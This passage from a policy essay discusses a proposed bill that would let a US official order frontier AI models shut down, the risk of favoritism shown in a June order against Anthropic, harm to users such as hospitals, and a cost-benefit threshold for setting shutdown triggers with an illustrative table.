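The June order shows how a shutdown power could be abused. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Officials may have believed the warning, so this doesn't prove they acted in bad faith. But requiring them to treat equally dangerous models alike, and to publish their reasons once it was safe, would make favoritism easier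 to detect.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favoritism. The company repeated its support for such a power in its statement objecting to the order. That support makes its complaint about the procedure more credible, although a large company may also be able to afford a formal process more easily than its smaller rivals.

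Shutdowns also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes concern among businesses that depend on these models. If a hospital uses one to sort urgent messages, switching it off could endanger patients. The bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but does not repeat that instruction for an emergency order. It requires companies to notify users of an order only "to the extent practicable", so notice may come after the system has stopped. The bill also gives customers no right of appeal.

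These costs help determine where to set the trigger. A restriction is worth imposing if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the harm if it is, e the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C the cost of the restriction. Officials should then act if p is greater than C ÷ (e × L). Suppose L is $50 billion, which is illustrative, as are the other numbers.

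| Restriction for one week | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Act if the danger is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one dangerous ability | $0.1 billion | 50% | 0.4% |
| Shut down a model that only its developer holds | $2 billion | 100% | 4% |
| Shut down a model that others have copied | $2 billion | 20% | 20% |

A single trigger for every measure will therefore be too strict for some measures and too loose for others. It makes little sense to wait until an incident "has occurred" before imposing a cheap restriction that would prevent half of a $50 billion loss. Even a fairly credible warning may not justify shutting down a widely copied model.

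Preparation would also lower the cost of a shutdown. If hospitals, banks and other heavy users had already tested a backup, a one-week shutdown might cost $500 million instead of $2 billion. Officials could then justify shutting down a model that only its developer holds when the chance of disaster is 1 percent, instead of 4 percent. The bill lists switching to a backup or an earlier version of a system among the measures for the Secretary to consider. Requiring companies and their most critical customers to rehearse that switch would probably make the power more useful than a larger fine would.
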